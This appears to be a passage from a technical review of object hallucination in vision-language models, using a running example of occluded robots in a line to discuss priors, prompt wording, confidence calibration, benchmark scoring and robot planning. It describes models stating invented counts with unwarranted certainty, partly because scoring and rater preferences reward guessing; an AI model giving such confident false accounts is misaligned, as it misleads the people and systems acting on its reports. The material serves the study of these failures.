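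Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured how well an object's surroundings can support a model's answer when the object itself is removed. They used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture, and kept only the pictures that contained the object. Then they blacked out the object's exact pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had an image model replace it with something unrelated.

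Seven open VLMs answered "yes" to 93–99 per cent of the questions on the intact pictures. They still answered "yes" to 67–94 per cent with the exact pixels blacked out, and to 44–84 per cent with the rectangle blacked out. After the replacement, the right answer was "no", but the six models in that test answered "yes" to 27–63 per cent.

A model that answers "yes" after an object is blacked out may be making a reasonable guess. A black patch shaped like a dog is fairly good evidence of a dog, and a black rectangle on a baseball player's hand probably covers a glove. Replacing the object is a harder test because the region then contains evidence against it, just as open floor is evidence against a third robot.

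The researchers also measured the margin between the two answers:

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

For an ideal reasoner, Δ would equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio, so it would fall whenever evidence disappeared. Δ did fall with every edit, but it mostly stayed above zero after the exact pixels were blacked out, so the answer usually did not change. Accuracy can therefore look stable while a model loses much of its evidence.

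With no image, Δ was close to zero. The questions alone therefore did little to make the models say "yes", so most of that tendency must have come from the surroundings. This matters for the robot line because expectations that come from the surroundings, unlike those that come only from the wording of a question, change with what else is in the picture.

Lan and colleagues then added "unknown" as a possible answer. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it. Under heavy noise, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B chose it about 80 per cent of the time, but the other five chose it at most 16 per cent of the time. All seven are open models, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the leading commercial models.

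### Familiar numbers and regular patterns

Some objects have an expected number of parts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element in pictures of familiar subjects. They gave birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removed one piece from a chessboard, then asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal had. Five VLMs, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average counting accuracy was 17.05 per cent overall and 1.01 per cent for three-legged birds.

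Of all the models' answers, 75.70 per cent matched the number that the normal version of the subject would have had, whereas errors from poor counting alone would have been scattered. If this average and the average accuracy cover the same questions, these answers make up about nine in ten of the errors. Resolution made little difference, so small detail was not the main cause of the errors. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, which suggests that surroundings strengthen expectations about number as well as about presence.

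On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the models generated more reasoning, then declined as they generated still more. *CounterCount* (2026) sets up the same conflict between the usual number and the visible one, and marks the part of each picture that determines the correct answer. Those marks could help researchers find out whether a model failed to detect that part or detected it but did not use it.

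Birds usually have two legs, but a line of robots has no usual number, so another of Vo and colleagues' tests is a closer comparison. They drew square grids in which the number of circles or tally marks per cell rose steadily from the edge to the centre, then altered one cell to break the pattern. They invented these grids, so the models could not have remembered them from training. The models still often gave the number that would have fit the pattern in the altered cell. A picture can thus create an expectation by itself, and the model may apply it even to a cell in full view.

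The equivalent in the robot line would be a gap. Suppose the robots stand half a metre apart, the fourth is missing, and the camera is 1 m high. The robot at 3 m is now directly in front of the one at 4 m, whose visible strip grows from 25 to 58 pixels, out of a full height of 75. That taller strip is the main evidence of the gap. A model that has picked up the regular spacing might still report five robots. The grid results make this error plausible, but we can't estimate how often it would happen from flat drawings without occlusion.

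### The wording of the question

The question "How many robots are there?" gives a model little information about the answer, while "What is each of the five robots doing?" supplies a number and calls for five descriptions. Even a small verbal cue can matter. Vo and colleagues found that counting accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name on the altered picture, such as "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes.

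A request can also refer to an absent object as if it were present. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied such requests in simulated homes. Most of their tests gave language models a task and, instead of an image, a written list of the objects in a room. The models had to turn the task into goals that a robot's planning software could use, such as "book inside carton". In the most extreme condition, the researchers replaced all the objects in the list with objects from an unrelated scene, so the right response was to produce no goals.

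The researchers then checked whether each model's output mentioned the missing objects. In the VirtualHome simulator, GPT-4o mentioned 60.91 per cent of them, and the other models mentioned between 20.08 and 70.68 per cent. In BEHAVIOR, a simulator with more literal tasks such as putting a modem under a table, GPT-4o mentioned only 9.87 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to VirtualHome's more abstract tasks, such as writing an email, which require the model to infer which objects it needs.

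In one example very similar to the robot line, the task was to put "the books" into a carton, but the scene contained no books. The model produced goals for two numbered books. The plural seems to have led it to assume at least two, and "the robots" in a question could have the same effect. This is only an illustration, as the researchers did not study hallucinated numbers.

Their measure also counts some harmless output as hallucination. In another condition, they mentioned an absent object in the instructions without changing the task's purpose, for example by telling the robot not to bump into a printer. They counted a model as hallucinating if it wrote the goal "not touching the printer", although it had only followed the instruction.

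The one test with images used absent objects of this kind. Three VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters mentioned between 31.84 and 46.90 per cent of these objects when they had only the image, and between 24.14 and 36.44 per cent when they had the written list as well. The evidence that a false premise misleads language models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it misleads VLMs looking at pictures.

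### Earlier items in a list

When a VLM describes the line robot by robot, its earlier descriptions act as part of the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with a benchmark called ROPE. They drew red boxes around five objects in each photograph and asked the model to name each object from a list of 50 classes. In some photographs all five objects belonged to one class (AAAAA), and in others each object belonged to a different class (ABCDE).

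The most informative comparison is between two ways of collecting the answers. In student forcing, the researchers fixed the format of the list and let the model fill in the five names, so any mistake stayed in the list while the model named the rest. In teacher forcing, they replaced each name with the correct one before the model went on to the next object. The table shows the percentage of correct names for photographs from the training portions of public datasets.

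| Model | Same class, own answers | Same class, corrected answers | Different classes, own answers | Different classes, corrected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 16.00 | 71.50 | 3.65 | 5.45 |
| IDEFICS | 18.70 | 76.15 | 0.64 | 10.06 |
| LLaVA-7B | 67.25 | 92.15 | 11.22 | 12.37 |
| LLaVA-34B | 85.20 | 95.81 | 33.91 | 25.31 |

When all five objects belonged to one class, a model could name four of them correctly (80 per cent) without using the picture, by copying the correct name it was given for the previous object. Qwen-VL and IDEFICS came close to that score with these corrections, up from less than 20 per cent without them. When the objects belonged to different classes, where copying doesn't help, the corrections made much less difference, and LLaVA-34B did worse with them.

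Repeating the same object name happens to be right for five apples, and would be right for five visible robots. But if the model has named two robots and the third place in the line is empty, the same tendency makes it more likely to report "the third robot". Chen and colleagues included a condition of this type, in which four objects of one class precede one of another (AAAAB). In their initial observations, models made more mistakes when a new class followed several repetitions.

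The study tested early models and is now mainly of historical interest. Even among these models, the effect was not universal. When all five objects were of the same class, GPT-4o named 89.25 per cent correctly when it handled them together and 73.92 per cent when it handled them one at a time. When the classes differed, it named 66.03 per cent correctly together and 54.31 per cent one at a time. The other objects seem to have given GPT-4o useful context.

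### Counting objects behind a black box

In all these studies, models that followed the expectation were wrong, or right only by luck. *CAPTURE*, the benchmark of patterned objects behind a black box, instead tests whether models can use an expectation correctly. To answer well, a model must recognise the pattern, count the visible objects and work out how many the box covers.

Pothiraj and colleagues built two sets of pictures. The real set has 924 photographs of 92 types of object, with an average of 61 objects per picture, 14 of them behind the box. The synthetic set has 1,250 drawings of 5 to 15 dots or squares arranged in a rectangle, circle or triangle, with an average of 10 objects, about 3 of them hidden. Each picture also exists without the box. If y is the true count, ŷ the model's answer and N the number of pictures, the error is

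sMAPE = (100 / N) × Σ |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

A response without a usable number receives the maximum error of 100 per cent. The table shows the results for the four models, all from 2024.

| Model | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Drawings, no box | Drawings, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34 | 14.75 | 5.90 | 9.71 |
| InternVL2 | 26.17 | 32.90 | 16.44 | 17.57 |
| Molmo | 25.90 | 32.49 | 8.40 | 17.73 |
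| Qwen2-VL | 18.96 | 29.33 | 6.63 | 11.74 |
| Average | 21.09 | 27.37 | 9.34 | 14.19 |

People had an error of 0.92 per cent on a sample of the covered drawings and 3.79 per cent on the photographs. On the same pictures, the models' average error was 15.00 per cent for the drawings and 26.83 per cent for the photographs. The pictures therefore contained enough information for a nearly perfect count. Most of the models' error on the photographs was also present without the box.

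CountGD, a specialised counting system, is a useful comparison because it counts only visible objects. On 149 photographs it had not trained on, its error rose from 3.15 per cent without the box to 10.34 per cent with it. This rise was larger than the VLMs' average, but CountGD's error was still lower than any VLM's. When the researchers gave the VLMs CountGD's count of the visible objects, the VLMs improved but remained less accurate than CountGD alone. On these photographs, assuming that no objects were hidden was more accurate than letting a VLM estimate how many were.

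The VLMs look slightly better on the drawings. With an average of 2.73 out of 10 objects hidden, a system that counted the visible objects perfectly and ignored the hidden ones would have an error of roughly 2.73 / (10 + 7.27), or 16 per cent. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had lower errors than that, so they must have inferred at least some of the hidden objects.

To find out where the models went wrong, Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of them the positions of objects as text. The models' average error on the covered photographs was 25.66 per cent without any coordinates, 17.34 per cent with those of the visible objects, and 10.01 per cent with those of the hidden objects as well. In the last case, the models only had to count a list. Mistakes in finding the visible objects, inferring the hidden ones and counting the list thus each seem to account for a substantial part of the error. GPT-4o's errors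 in the same three conditions were 14.75, 9.20 and 2.93 per cent, so it had little trouble counting the list.

The researchers also had an image generator paint over the box with a prediction of what was behind it. The average error fell only to 23.22 per cent, and GPT-4o's error rose slightly. The generated objects sometimes broke the pattern.

The models could often recognise the pattern. When they chose between rectangle, triangle and circle, their average accuracy was 80.39 per cent without the box and 69.41 per cent with it. When they counted only the hidden objects in the photographs, their average error was 57.91 per cent. That figure looks worse than the others partly because a miscount of the same size gives a larger percentage error when the count is small. Answering 4 instead of 3 gives an error of 14 per cent, while answering 21 instead of 20 gives 2 per cent.

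GPT-4o answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 too often, which the researchers link to common groupings and to numbers that form neat grids. InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL tended to answer 5 and 10, which are common in written text. A model with this tendency could report five robots even if the prompt contained no number.

*CAPTURE*'s error measure does not show whether a model counts too many objects or too few, and it penalises undercounting more than overcounting by the same amount. If there are five robots, an answer of nine gives an error of 29 per cent, while an answer of one gives 67 per cent. *CAPTURE*'s detailed results for the drawings show errors in both directions. GPT-4o answered "nine" for 50 pictures that contained six objects and "six" for only 28. For pictures with fifteen objects, InternVL2's most common answer was ten. The average error therefore does not measure how prone a model is to adding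 robots that are not there.

*CAPTURE* tests whether a model can infer hidden objects, so a model that reported only what it could see would lose marks. To test whether a model can keep to what it sees, researchers could show the same partly covered pictures and ask how many objects are visible. A model that included hidden objects in its answer would be presenting an inference as an observation.

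Arib, Akter and colleagues later improved this inference in *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) by adding a module to CountGD that estimates the internal features hidden objects would have produced. They trained the module on pairs of covered and uncovered pictures. On *CAPTURE*'s photographs, the extended model's mean absolute error was 28.79 per cent lower than CountGD's. The researchers say the model had no prior training on the task's data, but the photographs come from the same collection CountGD trained on.

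Their system is not a VLM, and it needs a map of the covered pixels as input. That map is easy to make when a black box covers part of the image. In the line of robots, the object blocking the view is itself one of the robots to be counted, and a system designed to fill in hidden objects would need some basis for stopping at one robot.

### How much of the error the prior explains

The prior may not explain every stubborn wrong answer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* on 15 models with 27 classic visual illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles of equal size look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. They also made altered versions in which the two circles did differ in size, and control versions of both without the surrounding circles. A model had to answer two opposite questions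 correctly, such as whether the circles were the same size and whether they were different sizes.

They compared how far accuracy fell between original and altered pictures, with and without the part that creates the illusion:

R = (fall in accuracy on illusions) / (fall in accuracy on controls)

When the pictures were changed, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72 to 4.45 per cent on the famous illusions and from 96.55 to 52.24 per cent on the plain controls, so R was 1.97. The researchers conclude that memory overrode perception. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy fell by about 40 points on both, giving an R of 1.01, which they interpret as competition between memory and perception. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, R was only 0.13, largely because its accuracy was just 22.41 per cent even on the original illusions. The researchers attribute its errors to weak vision.

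The controls are imperfect because removing the surrounding circles also removes clutter. Part of GPT-5's difficulty with the altered illusions may therefore have been visual.

When the researchers told GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy rose by 63.97 points on altered size illusions but fell by 84.30 points on the originals. The model seems to have switched its default answer from "same" to "different". The researchers instead take the rise as a sign that the model could see the change once it stopped relying on memory, but a model that could see the change should have stayed correct on the originals.

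Despite these doubts, the variation between models is good evidence against a single cause. The familiar illusions also favour the explanation based on prior expectations, since they probably appeared many times in the models' training data, whereas no model has a stored answer for one particular line of robots.

Using patching, Maheshwari and colleagues found that wrong answers about occlusion depended mostly on the named object in the picture. This seems to be only weak evidence against the prior, because their scenes gave a model little basis for expectations. The objects were all of different kinds, and most were at least partly visible.

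The two explanations are also compatible. Suppose a model sees only the first robot and answers "five" because robots in its training pictures usually came in groups. Covering that robot with noise would change the answer, because the model would no longer recognise a robot and infer a group from it. The answer would then depend on the named object, even though four of the five robots came from expectation.

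An experiment could separate these influences by combining pictures of the line with one, two and five robots, taken from 0.3 m and 1 m, with prompts that mention two robots, five robots or no number. The pictures from 0.3 m are identical, so any change in the count must come from the prompt, and a count above one when the prompt gives no number must come from training or the surroundings. From 1 m, the count should follow the picture. If it follows the prompt instead, either the encoder did not preserve the visible strips or the prompt outweighed them, and linear probes on the visual tokens could help determine which.

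## Why the false description sounds certain, and what happens when robots act on it

A VLM that puts the probability of five robots at 0.7, as in the Bayes example, can still answer "There are five robots", just as it would at 0.99. A person or planning program reading this answer cannot tell that it has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

### What "confidence" can mean

Researchers use "confidence" both for the probability a model gives to the next piece of its answer and for a percentage the model states in words. Readers also infer confidence from the tone of a sentence. All three can differ for the same answer.

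Suppose the model has produced "There are" and gives "five" a probability of 0.7 and "two" a probability of 0.3. If the software always takes the most probable word, the answer is "five" every time. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, about 70 per cent of the answers contain "five" and the rest contain "two", but all are worded with equal certainty. Either way, the software passes on the word without its probability, unless a developer has set it to include both.

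Even a stored token probability is a poor estimate of the probability that the claim is true. If the model split the 0.7 between "five" and "5", each token would look less certain, although the claim is the same. Averaging over a sentence can also hide doubt. If the words of "There are five robots" had probabilities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.98, the average would be 0.91, even though "five", the only word that gives the count, has a probability of 0.70.

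When a model writes "I am 90 per cent sure", it picks "90" in the same way as it picks "five", and nothing in decoding makes the two agree. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), researchers varied parts of the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before it rated its own confidence. In roughly 64 to 73 per cent of cases, its confidence ratings for what it saw hardly changed (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.1, where 0 means two distributions are identical). The stated confidence therefore often depended little on the reasoning before it.

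How certain the sentence sounds depends on what wording training has made likely. A model could learn to write "probably five" when the probability of five is 0.7 and "five" when it is 0.99, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

### How far confidence departs from accuracy

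A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the counts it gives with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent should be correct. Researchers often measure the mismatch by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. If a model assigned 90 per cent confidence to each of 100 counts and got 70 right, its ECE would be 20 percentage points.

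No study seems to have measured this for VLMs on occluded objects. The closest evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks and from inputs damaged in other ways. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) measured the stated confidence of two Qwen3-VL models on 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and visual reasoning. In *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), four models that accept text, images and sound rated their confidence as low, medium or high, with and without damage to all three inputs. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) took confidence from token probabilities and pooled the results over several levels of damage. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers.

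| Model | Kind of confidence | Input | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Stated | Undamaged | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stated | Undamaged | 40.1 |
| Four text, image and sound models | Stated | Undamaged | 5.8 |
| The same four models | Stated | Text, image and sound damaged | 10.5 |
| Uni-MoE-2 | Token probability | Several levels of damage | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Token probability | Several levels of damage | 23.7 |
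| Qwen2-VL-2B | Stated | Very dark photographs | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Token probability | Very dark photographs | 60.6 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the models, and none of those named in the table is a leading model as of late 2026. The most useful comparison is within *Modality Fault Lines*, where damaging the inputs nearly doubled the calibration error. The share of wrong answers that the models gave with high confidence rose from 17.08 to 31.53 per cent. Longer reasoning does not reliably improve calibration. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, asking the models to reason step by step made it worse for most of them.

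A large calibration error can come from underconfidence. On CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-drawn scenes with simple solid shapes, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly but had an ECE of 33.2 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 9 of those points, because only 9 per cent of the answers were wrong. The other 24 or more must come from answers where the model's stated confidence was lower than its accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter version had almost the same accuracy but an ECE of only 2.5 points. CLEVR is probably the most similar of the 13 benchmarks to counting robots, but such different results from two related models give little basis for predicting how a third would behave.

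For a robot system, it matters more whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the stated confidence of the two Qwen3-VL models had average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55.

Ferdous found that token probability can separate right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. Two small VLMs identified dishes in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time. Ferdous tested them on the original photographs and on versions with six kinds of damage at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged 0.87 to 0.90 in every condition. The model got 92 per cent of the moderately darkened photographs right, and on these token probability had an AUROC of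 0.92, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence. The paper also reports AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.49 for undamaged photographs and calls the difference statistically robust, but the model got 99 per cent of those right, so the comparison depends on about one wrong answer.

Neither stated confidence nor token probability gave adequate warning when the photographs were very dark. The model's accuracy fell to 22 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, yet its stated confidence was still 0.87 and its average token probability had fallen by only 0.057. This was a small test by one independent researcher, and it did not involve occlusion. But of the conditions tested, very dark photographs are the most like the low camera's view, because in both cases the image no longer contains the evidence needed to answer.

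High confidence can also come from text that would be the same without the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) takes the 20 per cent of each model's answers that depended least on the image and counts how many were both wrong and above that model's median confidence. A system that rejected only low-confidence answers would let these through. In *Look Before You Commit* (2026), which studies diffusion language models (models that can fill in the words of an answer out of order), nearly 90 per cent of high-confidence word choices did not depend on access to the image. This figure is not a hallucination rate, because much of any sentence is grammar. But it means a high average probability for "There are five robots" may come mostly from words the model could choose without the image.

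Calibration alone wouldn't solve the problem. If a model gave "five" a probability of 0.7 for every picture from the low camera and was right 70 per cent of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its statement "I see five robots" would still be a hallucination.

### How scoring rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, it earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

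A model that always answers "five" on 100 pictures from the low camera, with a 0.7 chance of being right on each, can expect 70 points when its answers are scored against the number of robots in the room. A model that correctly replies that the number can't be determined from the image gets 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

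They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer still earns 1 point and abstention 0, but an error now costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p exceeds t. For the robot count, with p = 0.7, the scores are as follows.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering "five" |
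|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. At t = 0.9, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so the model should abstain. At t = 0.5, it should answer. The threshold can reflect how much harm an error does in use. If a wrong count does nine times as much harm as a right count does good, a robot should act on the count only when its probability of being right is above 0.9.

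The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that guessing raises scores. The paper supports its account of real models with the survey of benchmarks and a proof. It does not compare models trained under different scoring rules, which would show how much of the guessing comes from the scoring. Developers also train models on signals other than benchmark scores. If human raters prefer confident answers, a model could learn to sound certain even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes this kind of pressure from human preferences as a separate explanation, alongside a mathematical argument that every language model will hallucinate on some input.

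Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use for describing a room. But they expect errors from models that have only learned to imitate text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they predict a hallucination rate at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. The number of robots in a particular room is just as arbitrary, and it probably appears nowhere in the training data.

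Their examples are all about text, but the argument also applies to images. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual training reward for VLMs depends on whether the final answer is right. This reward does not penalise a confident error more than an uncertain one, or require confidence to fall when the visual evidence is poor.

A stated threshold also works only if the model has a reasonable estimate of p. If the true chance is 0.7 but the model estimates 0.95, it will answer at t = 0.9 and lose 2 points on average. The calibration results make this a serious problem. Offering "unknown" as an answer may not be enough either, since six of the seven VLMs in Lan and colleagues' study never chose it, even with no image.

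The scoring rule also has too few categories to handle hidden robots. "I see one robot, and the work order lists five" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every response, and that some questions depend on context the grader doesn't have. For example, "How many robots are there?" may refer to the room or to the picture.

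### How the request adds false detail

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how VLMs respond when pressed for a detail that the picture lacks. They generated 600 pictures in which the requested detail was missing or illegible, such as a blurred name badge or a clock without hands. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each received five prompts per picture. The mildest was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the name was clearly visible. The next was a polite request to try to transcribe it, and the rest were increasingly forceful, ending with an order to provide the name immediately and without refusal. People then judged whether each answer contained invented detail.

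All three models hallucinated much more often at the second prompt than at the first, but the rate did not keep rising as the prompts became more forceful. It fell at the third prompt for Qwen3-VL-8B, at the fourth for Qwen2-VL-7B and at the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6. The paper's introduction overstates these results by claiming that more demanding tones consistently lowered the rate.

The sharp rise probably comes more from the change in task than from the change in tone. The first prompt is a question about whether something is visible, while the second implies that there is something to transcribe, just as a question about "each of the five robots" implies that there are five. In one of the paper's examples, a model filled in the time on an unreadable clock with a familiar value, about 10:10, and added that clock advertisements often show this time.

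The later falls in hallucination may not mean the models became more honest. Hong and colleagues counted a refusal for any reason as free of hallucination. One reply to the harshest prompt withheld the name on the badge to protect privacy, which suggests the badge had a readable name. In the clock examples printed in the paper, the harshest prompt also asks for the name on the clock instead of the time, so the task changed along with the tone.

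Asking for a longer description can also make a VLM invent objects. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected three early VLMs' descriptions of 500 photographs. They recorded where each object appeared as a fraction of the answer's length, and found that invented objects tended to come late. One explanation is that errors build up as the text grows.

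Two tests suggested that length was not the whole cause. In one, the researchers cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, which left fewer objects to describe. In the other, they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Invented objects appeared earlier in the answer in both tests, and earlier still when the prompt contained more description. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model begins to invent objects when it runs out of things it can recognise but the context still requires more description. The evidence fits this conclusion, although the earlier position does not by itself mean that the models invented more objects.

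If a VLM with a camera at 0.3 m were asked to describe all five robots in detail, it would have nothing to base the last four descriptions on.

Asking again in different words is a weak check on such an answer. When Zheng and colleagues used five prompts for each photograph, about 70 per cent of the invented mentions were of objects that appeared in more than one of the five answers. Token probability was also a weak check, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.72 for spotting invented objects. An object's position in the answer, a measure that doesn't use the picture, did about as well, at 0.71. These scores are well below the best values Ferdous reported, perhaps because a model can make many more kinds of mistake in an open-ended description than in a choice of four dishes.

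### From a false count to a robot's plan

If a planning program has five shelves to restock and receives the sentence "There are five robots", it assigns one shelf to each robot. If there are only two robots, three shelves stay empty. If the plan also requires every robot to report before the next stage begins, the two real robots wait indefinitely. When the VLM instead merges two robots into one long robot, the planner assigns one job where it could assign two. If one of those robots then drives away, the planner may also treat the floor where the other still stands as free.

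A planner that received the probability of an error along with the count could decide whether to check the count. Suppose sending jobs to missing robots wastes 300 seconds, while a roll call by radio takes 10. If the count has a 0.3 chance of being wrong, skipping the roll call wastes 90 seconds on average, so the planner should make it. If the planner receives only the word "five", it has no basis for making the roll call.

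These are constructed cases, but researchers have measured related failures in robot planning. *VLM-DEWM* (Tang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for factory robots that stores objects' positions and relations in a database outside the VLM. The VLM outputs a proposed action, the assumptions about the world behind it, and the expected result. The system checks these against the database before the robot moves.

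In simulated assembly tasks, researchers measured how often a planner had the right state for objects that were out of view. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the database was right 39.74 per cent of the time and completed 28 per cent of 50 trials. With the database, it was right every time and completed 94 per cent. GPT-5, tested only without the database, was right 34.62 per cent of the time and completed 12 per cent. The comparison favours the full system, which called the VLM 75 times per trial, while the plain models planned everything in a single call. Even so, the low scores show that the plain models kept track of unseen objects poorly.

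In another test, Tang and colleagues made a real robot arm drop parts on the way to their destination. The VLM planners without a memory detected that the part was no longer in the gripper, inferred that the arm had placed it, and went on to the next step. The researchers describe this mistake as consistent but do not count it separately. It resembles the robot-line error because the image did not show where the part was, and the models chose the answer that fitted the plan.

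A database does not help if the false description gets into it. Tang and colleagues give the example of vision software that merges two red cubes into one large block. The database then holds a single object, so the robot cannot follow an instruction to pick up one of the cubes. They describe this failure but did not measure it. Their simulations supplied perfect outlines of every object, and on the real arm they filtered out visual errors before these reached the database. The high success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the system handles a false count.

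Some of the system's safeguards could fail or even cause errors in the robot line. The system accepts a new object only after two consecutive observations, which removes brief false detections. But a VLM that reports five robots because of its prior may well report five again from the same camera, and the system would then accept the invented robots. The system also lowers its confidence in a stored object when it scans the object's location and does not find it. Unless that rule makes an exception for occlusion, it would gradually remove four real robots from the database because they are hidden behind the first.

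A VLM can also evaluate a robot group's behaviour. In GenSwarm, a system that uses language models to program groups of robots, a VLM reviews video of the robots. If three robots drifted away from a line while the camera was low, a VLM biased towards reporting five might approve the faulty program. This failure is hypothetical, but VLM reviewers do make mistakes. In the *LLM2Swarm* trial, ChatGPT-4o misidentified random wandering as flocking.

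### When one robot's guess becomes another's evidence

When several VLMs work together, one may receive only another's text description of an image, not the image itself. *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) examines how visual errors grow as such agents pass messages. A robot that reads "there are five robots" cannot tell whether the sender saw five, inferred five from a work order or repeated a third robot's message.

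Repetition can turn a moderate guess into apparent certainty. Suppose three robots each see only the robot in front of them, and each reports a 0.7 probability of five robots on the basis of the same work order. A fourth robot starts with five and two equally likely and treats the reports as independent. It multiplies the odds:

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, which is a probability of about 0.93

The correct figure is still 0.7, because the three reports repeat the same piece of evidence. The inflated figure is above the 0.9 threshold at which the fourth robot should act, while the correct one is well below it. If each message named its source, the fourth robot could see that all three reports came from one work order and count it once.

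## Training, decoding and prompting methods that reduce hallucination

Developers who cannot move the camera can still change how a VLM answers. They can train it further, adjust the scores of its possible next words, edit its internal vectors or reword the request. None of these methods adds evidence to the picture. From 0.3 m, the model can at best report one robot and say that others may be hidden. From 1 m, part of every robot is visible, so a good method must also stop the model from leaving out the rear ones. A method that only made the model mention fewer objects would improve its answer at 0.3 m but worsen it at 1 m.

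### What CHAIR and POPE measure

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two benchmarks. CHAIR compares the objects that a caption mentions with those that people have marked in the photograph. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *CONCOR*, it gives two figures, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR-S = captions that mention at least one absent object / all captions

CHAIR-I = mentions of absent objects / all object mentions

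If ten captions mention four objects each and three of the forty mentions are false, CHAIR-I is 7.5 per cent. CHAIR-S is 30 per cent if the false mentions are in three different captions, but 10 per cent if they are all in one. Longer captions also give a model more chances to make a false mention, and one is enough for a caption to count towards CHAIR-S.

A caption's style can also affect its CHAIR-S score. Chen, Li and colleagues had a model continue captions from neutral openings and from openings with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. The continuations were equally long, but CHAIR-S was 20.00 per cent after the neutral openings and 31.67 per cent after the descriptive ones, while CHAIR-I hardly changed. A method can therefore alter CHAIR-S by changing how a model writes, even if it doesn't directly affect which objects the model recognises.

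The full version of POPE, the yes-or-no benchmark that Lan and colleagues adapted, has 27,000 questions, half of them about absent objects. One set of absent objects is chosen at random, another contains objects that are common in the data, and an "adversarial" set contains objects that often appear alongside those in the picture.

Neither benchmark would detect the main error in the robot line. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that CHAIR covers only the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. Robots are not among them. Even if they were, CHAIR would accept "five robots" for a picture of one, because it checks whether a kind of object is present, not how many there are. POPE has the same weakness, since "yes" is the right answer to "Is there a robot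 in the image?" whether the model would count one robot or five.

Ordinary photographs contain many partly hidden objects, but neither score separates them from fully visible ones. Some counting benchmarks control occlusion. Arib and colleagues made covered versions of two counting datasets, FSC-147 and CARPK, to go with *CAPTURE*'s photographs. But like *CAPTURE*, these tests require a total that includes hidden objects.

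A test for the robot line would have to compare each reported robot with the view. Let R be the set of robots that a model reports as visible, and V the set of robots of which the camera captured at least a few pixels. Two figures are then enough:

false share = robots in R but not in V / robots in R

missed share = robots in V but not in R / robots in V

A model that reports five robots from 0.3 m has a false share of 80 per cent and misses none. One that reports only the front two from 1 m has a false share of zero but misses 60 per cent.

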